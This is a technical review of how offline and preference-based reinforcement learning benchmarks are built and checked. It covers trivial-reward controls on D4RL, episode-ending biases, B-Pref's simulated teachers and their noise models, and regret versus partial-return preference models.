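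Shin and colleagues kept datasets with a degradation above 20%, to leave room for a learned reward to beat the trivial ones. Five of the 17 qualified: two mazes, the traffic-merging task, Halfcheetah-random and one of three kitchen tasks for a robot arm. The mazes are safe choices, with degradations of 86% and 87%, but the borderline datasets are less so because the results come from three seeds with no reported spread. Halfcheetah-random's degradation is just under 20% when recalculated from the printed scores. For another kitchen dataset, the paper reports a degradation of 16.7%, but the constant reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so the degradation should be zero.

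A low degradation can also come from a weak optimiser. With the true reward, AWR scored 468 when trained on expert recordings of the halfcheetah, against 4,096 on the mediocre ones. The optimiser probably failed on the expert data. If so, the zero degradation there is little evidence about whether the task needs a reward. A high degradation shows that the task can't be solved with an uninformative reward, but an agent trained on a wrong reward that happens to correlate with the true one could still score well.

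### Why the recordings can be enough

Part of the explanation is that many offline algorithms are close to imitation. AWR trains the policy to copy recorded actions, and gives each action the weight

exp((G − V) / β),

where G is the return that followed the action in the recording, V is the return the algorithm expects from that state, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If all rewards are zero, G and V are both zero and every action has a weight of exp(0) = 1. AWR then copies all recorded actions equally, which is behavioural cloning. If an expert made the recordings, the copy should be good whatever the reward. In the Maze2D recordings the ball travels between random places, so an agent that copies them just wanders.

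Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on wrong rewards can also outperform the behaviour recorded in their training data, which imitation can't explain. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using ten seeds per setting on the D4RL locomotion tasks. The wrong rewards were zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, agents trained on these rewards clearly outperformed both the recorded behaviour and behavioural cloning, and in some cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

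Li and colleagues traced this to pessimism. An offline agent can't try unfamiliar actions, so many offline algorithms treat them as if they would turn out badly. The agent therefore prefers behaviour that keeps it, in the long run, in situations the recordings cover. They call this the survival instinct, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward while always staying within the data. If every way of staying within the data is good under the true reward, the agent will do well almost regardless of the reward it is given.

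Their small grid world shows the mechanism. The true reward is 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recording ended if the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay with it indefinitely. The algorithm assigned the lowest possible value to whatever followed a recording that ended early, so it learned to avoid the lava and go to the key. It learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards, including the reversed one, which rewards touching lava. Behavioural cloning failed on the same data.

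The effect weakened when the data were more varied. Some of the datasets for the hopper and for walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, mix behaviour from many policies, so an agent can stay within the data and still behave poorly. On these datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained on the true reward. This agrees with Shin and colleagues' advice to use random or multi-task recordings.

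The two studies disagree about the mixed dataset Hopper-medium-replay. Shin and colleagues measured no degradation on it, with scores of 1,127 for the constant reward and 1,046 for the true one. The studies used different algorithms and different trivial rewards, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' tests, the algorithm CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every Walker2d dataset, while two algorithms that are more pessimistic generally did well on Walker2d-medium. The result of a control therefore applies to a particular combination of dataset and algorithm, and researchers who change the algorithm need to run the control again.

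Li and colleagues also proposed a score for how much a dataset helps an agent with a wrong reward. The score is the optimal return divided by the gap between the optimal return and the return from the worst of the three wrong rewards. If the optimal return is 100 and the worst wrong reward earns 80, the score is 100/20 = 5, and it becomes infinite if the gap is zero. Shin and colleagues instead use the best-performing trivial reward. Their approach is better for vetting a benchmark, because one successful trivial reward is enough to cast doubt on a high benchmark result.

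### What newer papers report

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, noted that most papers on offline preference learning had used D4RL. They built new datasets in two other simulators, Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, and tested them with zero, random and negative rewards as a control. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses their Meta-World datasets because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards.

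Using Meta-World doesn't guarantee that a task requires a good reward. Li and colleagues recorded their own data for 15 Meta-World tasks, using a scripted controller to make 10 clean and 100 noisy recordings per task. On those data, their most pessimistic algorithms often did as well with wrong rewards as behavioural cloning did. The simulator was the same, so the difference in results must come from how the researchers collected the data and which algorithms they trained.

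Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests for *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* on the DeepMind Control Suite to avoid the survival instinct. Others still use the doubtful datasets. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) reported their main results in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* on six D4RL datasets, four of which had fallen below the 20% threshold. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) cited Shin and colleagues in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but used two of the same four datasets, alongside two walker2d datasets and Meta-World. The main tables in these last two papers include an agent trained on the true reward but none trained on a trivial reward.

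Habit and comparability probably explain much of this. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls the D4RL locomotion tasks the most widely used benchmark in offline reinforcement learning, and a new method is easier to compare with old ones on the same datasets.

Rajaram and colleagues' results show why the missing row matters. They measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true reward across all recorded steps. On Hopper-medium-expert with unaltered human labels, an existing method, Preference Transformer, learned a reward with a correlation of −0.09. The agent trained on it scored 89.6, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 80.8. Both scores varied widely between runs, so the nine-point difference means little, but the agent trained on the learned reward did at least about as well. On one kitchen dataset,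 after the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the same method's reward had a correlation of −0.26 and led to a score of 53.4, against 54.0 for the true reward.

Rajaram and colleagues suggest that training on rewards learned from high-quality preferences can work better than training on the environment's own reward. This is possible, since two rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour. The simpler explanation is that the reward hardly matters on these datasets. A control with a constant reward would help to distinguish these explanations.

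These datasets are still useful, because a misleading reward can lower the score. On Hopper-medium-replay, Luu and colleagues trained the same optimiser on two rewards. It scored 87.5 with the true reward and 36.5 with a reward learned from only ten comparisons. Their own method, which uses the ten comparisons to label many more pairs automatically, reached 91.1. The 36.5 is good evidence that the reward from ten comparisons was bad. But without a score for a trivial reward, we can't tell how much the better reward contributed to the 91.1. Testing a trivial reward would take a few more training runs and no labels.

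### How episode endings give the answer away

In the hopper task, a fall ends the episode, so a constant positive reward favours staying upright because a longer episode collects more of it. AWR therefore gives more weight to actions from longer recordings. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and two recordings pass through the same state, one lasting another 100 steps and the other another 20. The expected return from that state is 60, so the return of the long recording is 40 above it and that of the short one is 40 below. With β = 20, the weights are exp(2) and exp(−2), and AWR copies the long recording about 55 times as strongly as the short one.

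Shin and colleagues' scores fit this explanation. On Hopper-random, the zero reward scored 29.1 and the constant reward scored 129.8, slightly more than the true reward. All halfcheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so a constant reward can't favour longer ones. On Halfcheetah-medium, the zero and constant rewards scored within about 2% of each other.

Deleting the markers that show where an episode ended doesn't ensure that a task requires a good reward. When Li and colleagues removed them from the hopper and walker2d data and trained agents on wrong rewards, several agents still did well. The recordings still stopped where the robot fell, and a pessimistic algorithm avoids places where the data run out.

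Agents that learn by acting in the environment can benefit from episode endings too. Freire and colleagues built a pair of tasks, EarlyTerm, to detect this. The agent moves back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, and from one of them it can also move to a final state that ends the episode. Every state has a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and a reward of −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

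Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and rewards the agent for fooling it. Of three implementations tested, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Many implementations of imitation learning wrongly treat the end of an episode as worth zero. If the learned reward is positive everywhere else, the agent will prolong every episode, and if it is negative, the agent will end every episode early. Either bias gives a perfect score on one of the two tasks even if the agent has learned nothing about the goal. No fixed bias can pass both tasks, because they differ only in the sign of the reward.

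The preference learner failed less predictably. It compared segments of equal length, which all have the same partial return in EarlyTerm. The labels therefore contained no information, and the reward network kept its random initial values. Some runs reached expert level and others did no better than random behaviour, depending on whether those values happened to favour the right choice.

### The constant that comparisons cannot detect

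EarlyTerm is an extreme case of a general weakness in learning from partial returns. Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change comparisons between equally long segments. On the delivery grid, three moves over plain road have a partial return of −3, and three moves that include one coin have −2. The gap is 1, so the probability of preferring the segment with the coin is 0.73. Adding 2 to each move's reward changes the partial returns to 3 and 4, but the gap and the probability stay the same.

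Adding a constant to the reward can completely change the best behaviour, however. In a simpler task from Knox and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If the goal is four steps away, going straight there returns −4, and wandering for 100 steps first returns about −100. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, making it +1, the direct route returns 4 and wandering returns about 100, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between equally long segments cannot distinguish these two rewards.

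A large reward at the goal only postpones the problem. On the delivery grid, the shift would raise the return of the four-move trip from 47 to 55, and a van circling on plain road would exceed that after 56 moves.

Even unlimited labels from a perfect teacher can't correct this, since the labels are the same for both rewards. The constant the learner ends up with depends on its starting values and on conventions in the code. For example, Christiano and colleagues shift learned rewards to an average of zero, which would turn a reward of −1 everywhere into 0 everywhere and leave the agent no reason to go to the goal.

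Comparisons can identify the constant if segments continue past the end of an episode and the learner knows that nothing after the end earns a reward. For example, a segment might reach the goal in one move and then stay there for two steps. Under the original reward, its partial return is −1, compared with −3 for a segment of three moves elsewhere, so a teacher would prefer it with a probability of 0.88. Under the shifted reward, the partial returns would be 1 and 3, and the probability would be 0.12. The labels would therefore be strong evidence against the shifted reward. Knox and colleagues also show that a teacher who judges by regret avoids the problem, because the shift changes which moves are optimal and so changes the teacher's preferences.

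### Fixed-length episodes

The usual remedy is to make every episode equally long. If all episodes last T steps, adding a constant c to each step's reward raises every return by cT without changing the ranking of behaviours. In the goal task, suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and the agent waits at the goal with zero reward after arriving. Going straight there gives a return of −4, and never arriving gives −100. Adding 2 to every step, including the waiting, changes these returns to 196 and 100, so reaching the goal is still better. The ranking is also preserved in tasks that never end, for the same reason.

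Shin and colleagues rebuilt CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, so that every episode lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell or the cart left the visible track. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour and used these recordings and simulated preferences to train one agent to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole spun clockwise for an average of 71 steps per episode and anticlockwise for 72. The agent trained to spin it clockwise did so for 128 steps, and the one trained to spin it anticlockwise did so for 190. Like EarlyTerm, this design requires opposite behaviour in the same world, so an agent that ignores its reward can't do well at both kinds of spinning.

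Fixed episode lengths don't prevent an agent from succeeding by imitation. Every Halfcheetah episode is equally long, yet on Halfcheetah-medium an agent trained with a constant reward still scored within 3% of one trained with the true reward. A designer who has fixed the episode length therefore still has to run the trivial-reward control.

Fixed-length episodes also hide a fault in the learner. Many tasks, such as deliveries, end when the agent succeeds or fails, and a method that can't determine the constant may fail on them even if it does well on every fixed-length benchmark. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers adopted fixed lengths partly because learning from partial returns does so badly without them. In their own grids, where episodes ended at the destination or at a failure, learning from partial returns performed "catastrophically poorly" without a workaround, with both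 simulated and human labels.

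## Simulating the preferences

A simulated teacher that always picks the segment with the higher partial return makes none of the errors a person would. Christiano and colleagues used such a teacher, as did the later studies that Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to improve on. The B-Pref teacher is a short program with five settings, each of which adds one kind of human imperfection, but it still compares partial returns. A designer could have the teacher compare regret instead, and that choice can change which algorithm performs best.

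### The B-Pref teacher, line by line

The program receives two segments of equal length and looks up the true reward of every step. It then does the following:

1. If both partial returns are below a skip threshold, it gives no label and the system discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the partial returns differ by less than a tie threshold, it labels the segments equally good.
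3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, choosing A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(W(A) − W(B)))).
4. With probability ε, it flips that preference.

The rationality constant β controls how closely the teacher's choice follows the scores. At β = 0 the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that it picks the segment with the higher W approaches 1.

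W is a partial return that gives more weight to recent steps. The last step of the segment has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. This reverses ordinary discounting, which shrinks later rewards, to imitate a person who remembers the end of a clip best. If γ is 1, W is the plain partial return. If γ is 0.9 and the segment has 50 steps, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight and the first step has almost none.

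Suppose robot A walks well for 40 steps, earning 1 per step, and then lies on the ground for ten. Robot B lies on the ground for 40 steps and walks well for the last ten. Their partial returns are 40 and 10, but with γ = 0.9 their weighted scores are 3.4 and 6.5, so the teacher prefers B.

Lee and colleagues define six teachers. Five each differ from the perfect one, Oracle, in a single setting, so researchers can see the effect of each imperfection separately.

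| Teacher | β | γ | Flip rate ε | Skip threshold | Tie threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | adaptive | 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | adaptive |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's appendix prints Mistake's flip rate as 0, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text gives 0.1.)

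A fixed threshold would mean different things in tasks with different reward scales, so the adaptive threshold depends on how well the agent currently performs:

threshold = 0.1 × (segment length / episode length) × average return of the current policy.

If episodes last 1,000 steps, segments last 50 and the policy earns a return of 400 per episode, an average segment earns 20 and the threshold is 2. The Skip teacher then discards any pair in which both segments earn less than 2, and the Equal teacher labels the pair a tie when their returns differ by less than 2. When the policy improves to 800 per episode, the threshold rises to 4.

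Designers who copy this program into another environment should check the sign of the rewards. In the DeepMind Control Suite, which supplies B-Pref's walking tasks, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so a skip threshold of 0 never discards anything. On the delivery grid, three moves over plain road have a partial return of −3 and three over brick have −6. Both are below 0, so even Oracle would discard the pair, and the learner would never learn that brick has a lower reward. The skip threshold has to be minus infinity there. The adaptive tie threshold also fails if the policy's average return is negative. The Equal teacher would then never call a tie, because the absolute difference between two partial returns can't be below a negative threshold.

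### Noisy teachers and mistaken teachers

Stoc and Mistake both give wrong labels, but Stoc errs mostly when the two segments have nearly equal partial returns. It picks the better segment 52% of the time when the returns differ by 0.1 and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake is right 90% of the time in both cases.

Stoc's errors are easier for the usual learner to handle because the learner's preference model uses the same formula with β = 1. The model predicts nearly even odds on close pairs, so with enough labels the true reward gives the best fit. Mistake's errors don't fit the model. If the true reward gives a gap of 5, the model predicts a wrong label in fewer than one in 100 comparisons, but Mistake produces one in ten. To match that error rate, the learned gap would have to shrink to 2.2, where the model predicts 90% correct labels. A true gap of 0.1 would have to grow to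 2.2 for the same reason. One reward function has to fit many overlapping segments and can't match every pair exactly, but the labels push all gaps towards the same size because they show only which segment is better, not by how much.

Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the true reward, which the designer often chose for other reasons. Suppose two 50-step segments earn an average of 0.50 and 0.52 per step. Their partial returns differ by 1, so Stoc labels the pair correctly 73% of the time. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the task and its optimal behaviour stay the same, but the gap becomes 10 and Stoc almost never errs. B-Pref adjusts its thresholds to the reward scale but leaves β at 1 in every task. A lower score with Stoc on one task than on another may therefore reflect only the size of the rewards. Choosing β separately for each task, so that the teacher's error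 rate is the same in all of them, would be safer.

### How PEBBLE and PrefPPO fared

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO ten times for each combination of task and teacher and reported the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of outliers. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The paper's discussion of the results doesn't cover the Myopic teacher.

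On the harder tasks, such as making the four-legged robot walk, Equal and Skip led to better results than Oracle, even though Oracle always picks the better segment. One likely reason is that Oracle gives the same label whether the two segments differ in reward by 0.1 or by 20. The loss for such a label keeps falling as the learned gap widens, so training on near-ties makes the reward network exaggerate small differences. A label of "equally good" pulls the learned gap towards zero, which is much closer to the true gap. Skip removes some of these near-ties, since two segments that both earn almost no reward also differ by almost nothing. In the paper's pseudocode, a skipped pair still counts towards the number of queries in a session, so Skip achieved its better results with no more labels than Oracle.

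Oracle's score is therefore not an upper bound. An algorithm can do better with an imperfect teacher even without a bug or a lucky run.

The researchers also tried a standard protection against wrong labels, replacing the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. This amounts to assuming, as Christiano and colleagues did, that one answer in ten is random. It improved results marginally on the two-legged walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries.

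Later papers often use only some of the six teachers. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for detecting wrong labels, defines Oracle, Equal and Mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues trained on all four of B-Pref's tasks and several others with a scripted teacher that uses the true reward, and tested noisy labels separately.

### Errors that depend on the segments

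The Mistake teacher's errors are uniform noise, because it is equally likely to mislabel every pair, whether obvious or confusing. People probably make more errors on some kinds of pairs than on others. For example, they may confuse two segments that look alike, or overlook a ball that is barely visible in the corner. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines feature-dependent noise as label errors whose probability depends on the contents of the two segments.

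They tested several rules for deciding which labels to flip:

- **Distance** noise flips labels more often when the segments are similar. In one version, the probability of a flip is 1 divided by the squared distance between the two sequences of states and actions, up to a maximum of 1. Another version measures the distance between compressed descriptions of the segments that a neural network produces.
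- **Magnitude** noise flips labels when the robot applies much more force at its joints in one segment than in the other, on the theory that violent movements are hard to judge.
- **Margin** noise flips the labels of the pairs that the current learned reward scores most nearly equal.
- **Hybrid** noise combines the margin rule with the distance or magnitude rule.

Li and colleagues assume that the order of the segments doesn't affect the chance of a flip, but in their formula for magnitude noise, swapping the segments changes that chance from p to 1 − p. A designer who reuses the formula should replace the signed difference in force with its absolute value.

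### Why a filter for uniform noise misses them

*RIME*'s filter compares each label with the current reward network's prediction. If the network gives segment A a 95% chance of being preferred and the label is B, the mismatch is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. A label of A would give 0.05. The filter keeps labels with a small mismatch and flips some of those with a large one. Uniform noise puts many of its errors on pairs where the network is already confident, so those errors produce large mismatches and are easy to detect.

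With margin noise, all the errors fall on pairs where the network is unsure. If the network gives A a 52% chance, a wrong label has a mismatch of 0.73 and a correct one has 0.65, which is too close for any threshold to separate them reliably. Errors that follow a visible feature are also hard to detect, because the network can learn the pattern. If the teacher consistently prefers violent movements, the network will learn to predict that preference, and the wrong labels will agree with its predictions.

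Li and colleagues trained simulated robots with *RIME*'s method and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. The table shows the average final return over five runs for some of the noise types.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Halfcheetah, 10% | Halfcheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
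| Distance | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Distance and margin | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Magnitude and margin | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |

On halfcheetah, margin noise was clearly worse than uniform noise. With 30% of the labels flipped, it reduced the return from 473 to 182, a gap much larger than the spread between runs. With 40% flipped, the return was about 2, compared with 309 under uniform noise. On the walker, however, *RIME*'s method performed better under margin and magnitude noise than under uniform noise in most settings.

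The paper reports that feature-dependent noise was harder than uniform noise in 83% of cases at the 10% level. This count includes even small differences, such as a return of 568 with magnitude noise against 575 with uniform noise on the quadruped. The results also varied by robot. All eight types of feature-dependent noise gave lower returns than uniform noise on halfcheetah and the quadruped, but only four did on the walker. The quadruped results varied so much between runs (575 ± 270 for uniform noise at 10%) that five runs are too few to settle most of the comparisons there.

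Li and colleagues also compared *RIME*'s method with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three algorithms that have no filter. The filter came first in 6% of cases on halfcheetah, 37% on the walker and 44% on the quadruped. They see this as a sign that filtering often doesn't help. The halfcheetah result is convincing, but four equally good algorithms would each come first about 25% of the time, so the filter did better than chance on the walker and the quadruped. SURF often did worst. It uses its own learned reward to label extra pairs, which probably multiplies any error in the original labels.

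Margin noise is a poor basis for ranking algorithms because it depends on the learner's current reward network. Two algorithms trained with 20% margin noise receive wrong labels on different pairs, so they don't have the same teacher. Distance and magnitude noise avoid this problem because they depend only on the segments. Margin noise is still a good stress test of a single algorithm.

### The same error rate can do different amounts of damage

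A vision-language model can also act as the teacher. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to compare images from the pole-balancing task CartPole. The smallest model mislabelled 46% of the pairs, only slightly better than guessing. An agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with uniform noise at the same rate.

Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images. Confusing two poles that lean at nearly the same angle does little harm, because their true rewards are nearly equal. Stoc's errors are mild for the same reason. Uniform noise, however, also reverses the labels of pairs in which one pole is upright and the other has fallen, and those labels matter most for learning.

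The two larger models had error rates of 7% and 0.8%, but agents trained on their labels did worse than agents trained on labels with equal amounts of uniform noise (−158 against −22, and −46 against −23). The researchers ran the larger models only once, so these differences may be due to chance. In a robot football task, the three models mislabelled between 30% and 46% of pairs, and no agent learned the task from either kind of label, so the football results provide little evidence about the effect of the noise.

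A benchmark would be more useful if it reported a teacher's error rate separately for pairs with small, medium and large gaps in true return, rather than only overall. The designer can calculate these rates easily because the true reward is known.

### Partial return or regret

All six B-Pref teachers judge a segment by the rewards inside it, which sometimes produces odd preferences. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends just before the crash, so its partial return is 0. In another clip, a car that was about to crash turns away and only scrapes the wall, for a partial return of −1. A teacher that compares partial returns prefers the first clip, although most people would probably prefer the second.

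Knox and colleagues propose comparing regret instead. The regret of a move is the return the agent could expect by acting optimally from its current state, minus the return it could expect by making this move and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal move has a regret of 0, and any other move has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its moves. If chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

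regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the best return the agent can still earn from a given state. The preference model has the same form as before, with the sign reversed because lower regret is better:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal five steps away, V is −5 at the start. In segment A, the agent takes two steps towards the goal. Its partial return is −2, and V at the end is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In segment B, the agent takes two steps away from the goal. Its partial return is also −2, but V at the end is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A teacher that compares partial returns has no preference, while one that compares regrets prefers A with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 0.98.

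The two formulas agree if the segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. V(start) is then the same for both segments and V(end) is 0, so only the partial returns differ. A benchmark can show which formula is better by comparing short segments from different places, but not by comparing whole episodes from one starting point.

The formulas also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the purchase has a high partial return, but its regret is still positive because buying the ticket was a poor decision on average. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the quality of the decision or the outcome, and that instructions or the design of the labelling interface can influence which they choose.

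Regret-based preferences are harder to simulate than those based on partial return. A teacher that compares partial returns only adds up rewards, while one that compares regrets needs the best possible return from every state. Value iteration can compute this on a small grid. For a simulated robot, the designer would have to estimate it, for example from an agent trained on the true reward, and that agent's errors would affect the labels.

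The learner has a similar problem, because each adjustment to the candidate reward also changes which behaviour is optimal. Knox and colleagues avoid planning from scratch each time by preparing a library of policies. For each policy, they calculate in advance how many coins, roadblocks and other rewarded or penalised features it would meet starting from each cell. Multiplying these counts by the candidate reward's weights gives each policy's return, and the highest return approximates the optimal one. They built the library for the delivery map from 70 randomly chosen sets of weights, and removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward so that the learner didn't start with the answer.

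### What noiseless labels leave out

Regret also has a theoretical advantage over partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that the reward is always identifiable from labels based on regret, meaning that unlimited comparisons would determine it well enough to fix the optimal behaviour. With labels based on partial return, the reward is sometimes not identifiable.

In their counterexample, the agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives a prize half the time and −10 the other half. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A teacher without noise that compares partial returns prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing in both cases. The labels are therefore identical, and no algorithm can learn from them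 which action the agent should take.

Noiseless regret labels distinguish the two worlds. If the prize is 11, the teacher prefers the risky action to the safe one, even in segments where the agent lost, because taking the risk was the right choice. If the prize is 9, the teacher prefers the safe action.

The same failure can occur without randomness. Suppose an agent can finish a task with either two ordinary moves or one shortcut with a reward of −10. If each ordinary move has a reward of −4, the ordinary route is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the shortcut is better, because the ordinary route totals −12. A noiseless teacher that compares single moves prefers an ordinary move to the shortcut in both cases. Longer segments would reveal the difference between these cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct an environment with the same problem for any fixed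 segment length.

The proof for regret relies on the fact that a segment has zero regret, the lowest possible, only if every move in it is optimal. With unlimited comparisons, the labels rank all segments, and the top-ranked segments are exactly the optimal ones, which together contain every optimal move in every state. Any reward that reproduces all the labels must rank the same segments at the top, so it must have the same optimal behaviour.

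Noise can make partial-return labels more informative, because the teacher makes fewer errors when the gap between the partial returns is larger. In the example with the prize, a teacher with β = 1 would mistakenly prefer playing safe to winning in about one of every 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and in about one of every 8,100 if it is 9. A learner could use this difference to tell the two worlds apart, but it would need many thousands of comparisons of the same pair, and the teacher's errors would have to follow the formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch".

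Comparisons between single-step segments also contain no information about the discount factor, because they depend only on immediate rewards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for 1.5. The agent should wait if the discount factor is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 1.35, but not if it is 0.5, which makes it worth 0.75. Single-step labels based on partial return are identical in both cases. Partial-return labels also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, as the trivial-reward controls showed.

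These limits apply to B-Pref's Oracle because it is a noiseless teacher that compares partial returns. Learning can still succeed on some tasks. On a map where every plausible set of prices leads to the same route, the order of the segments is enough to find that route.

### The test on random grids

Knox and colleagues checked whether regret also helps with limited data. On each of their 100 random delivery grids, they labelled the same random three-move segments once by partial return and once by regret. Each learner then fitted a reward to the labels made with its own formula. The table shows the number of grids on which the resulting policy was near-optimal.

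| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret learner performed better than the partial-return learner for every number of comparisons tested, with or without noise in the labels. The difference in returns was statistically significant except when there were only three comparisons. The regret learner did about as well with 100 comparisons as the partial-return learner with 1,000.

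A smaller test added chance. On 5×5 grids, a safe cell paid 50 and ended the episode, and each risky cell ended it with an even chance of a high or a low reward. The researchers used 3,000 comparisons and ten grids for each pair of rewards. The regret learner was near-optimal on every grid. The partial-return learner's results depended on the rewards:

| High and low reward | Better choice | Near-optimal, noiseless labels | Near-optimal, noisy labels |
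|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −50 | Safe cell | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 and −1 | Safe cell by a narrow margin | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 and −50 | Risky cell | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 and −1,000 | Safe cell | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the rewards were 1,000 and −50, the risky cell was worth 475 on average, far more than the safe cell, but the labels showed only that winning was better than the safe cell and losing was worse. Noise didn't help, because a teacher with β = 1 almost never errs on a gap of hundreds. It's less clear why noise helped so much when the rewards were 100 and −1,000. The gap between winning and the safe cell was still about 50, far too large for errors to occur in 3,000 comparisons. The success may come more from how the fitting procedure sets the reward's scale than from information in the labels.

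### When labels follow regret but the learner assumes partial return

If people judge by regret, most existing algorithms use the wrong formula, yet they often work well. Knox and colleagues explain why in their follow-up study.

An algorithm that assumes partial return fits a number to each move so that the sums over segments predict the labels. If the labels follow regret, the best-fitting numbers are the negated regrets of the moves, which reinforcement learning researchers call optimal advantages. In the task with the goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. The algorithm then treats these numbers as rewards and trains an agent to maximise their total.

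The mistake is harmless when the advantages are exact. The best move in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other moves have negative advantages, so the highest possible total is 0. An agent can reach it only by always choosing an optimal move. The discount factor also doesn't matter, since discounting a string of zeros changes nothing.

The advantage can be easier to learn from than the true reward. The true reward is −1 for every step, so the agent has to discover by trial and error which steps bring it closer to the goal, while the advantage gives it this information immediately. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in 100 random worlds. It learned faster with an advantage function estimated from 100,000 noiseless comparisons than with the true reward. A benchmark that divides an agent's score by that of an agent trained on the true reward can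 therefore give a result above 1, even though the learned function isn't the true reward.

Even small errors in the estimates cause problems for the planning van described earlier. If the best move in each cell gets 0.1 instead of 0, a loop of such moves has a positive total, so the van keeps circling. If the estimates are slightly negative, the van may end the episode early even when it should keep going.

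Knox and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts the highest score in each state from all scores in that state, so the best move is again worth 0. The planning van and the van that took the highest-scoring move then performed identically on all 90 small grids. The researchers advise against this in practice, because it could change the optimal behaviour if the labels follow partial return. The other remedy includes segments that continue past the end of the episode with zero reward. This brought the highest scores much closer to 0, though not all the way, and the designer doesn't need to know which formula the teacher follows.

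They also apply this reading to language models. Developers commonly fit a reward to comparisons of single responses, then train the model to maximise each response's reward separately, even in multi-turn conversations. If the fitted numbers are rewards, this ignores how a response affects the rest of the conversation. If they are advantages, they already include later effects, and choosing the highest-scoring response each time is correct. This argument depends on people judging responses by regret, and the formula still needs checking before use. The researchers warn that learning from partial returns frequently introduces an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging episodes.

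### Labels that favour the learner

In the test on 100 grids, each learner received labels made with its own formula, so the results show how well each learner does when its assumption about the teacher is correct. They don't show which learner to use when the teacher's formula is unknown. The regret learner's labels were also more informative because they took account of what would happen after each segment ended, and this difference alone could have produced its lead.

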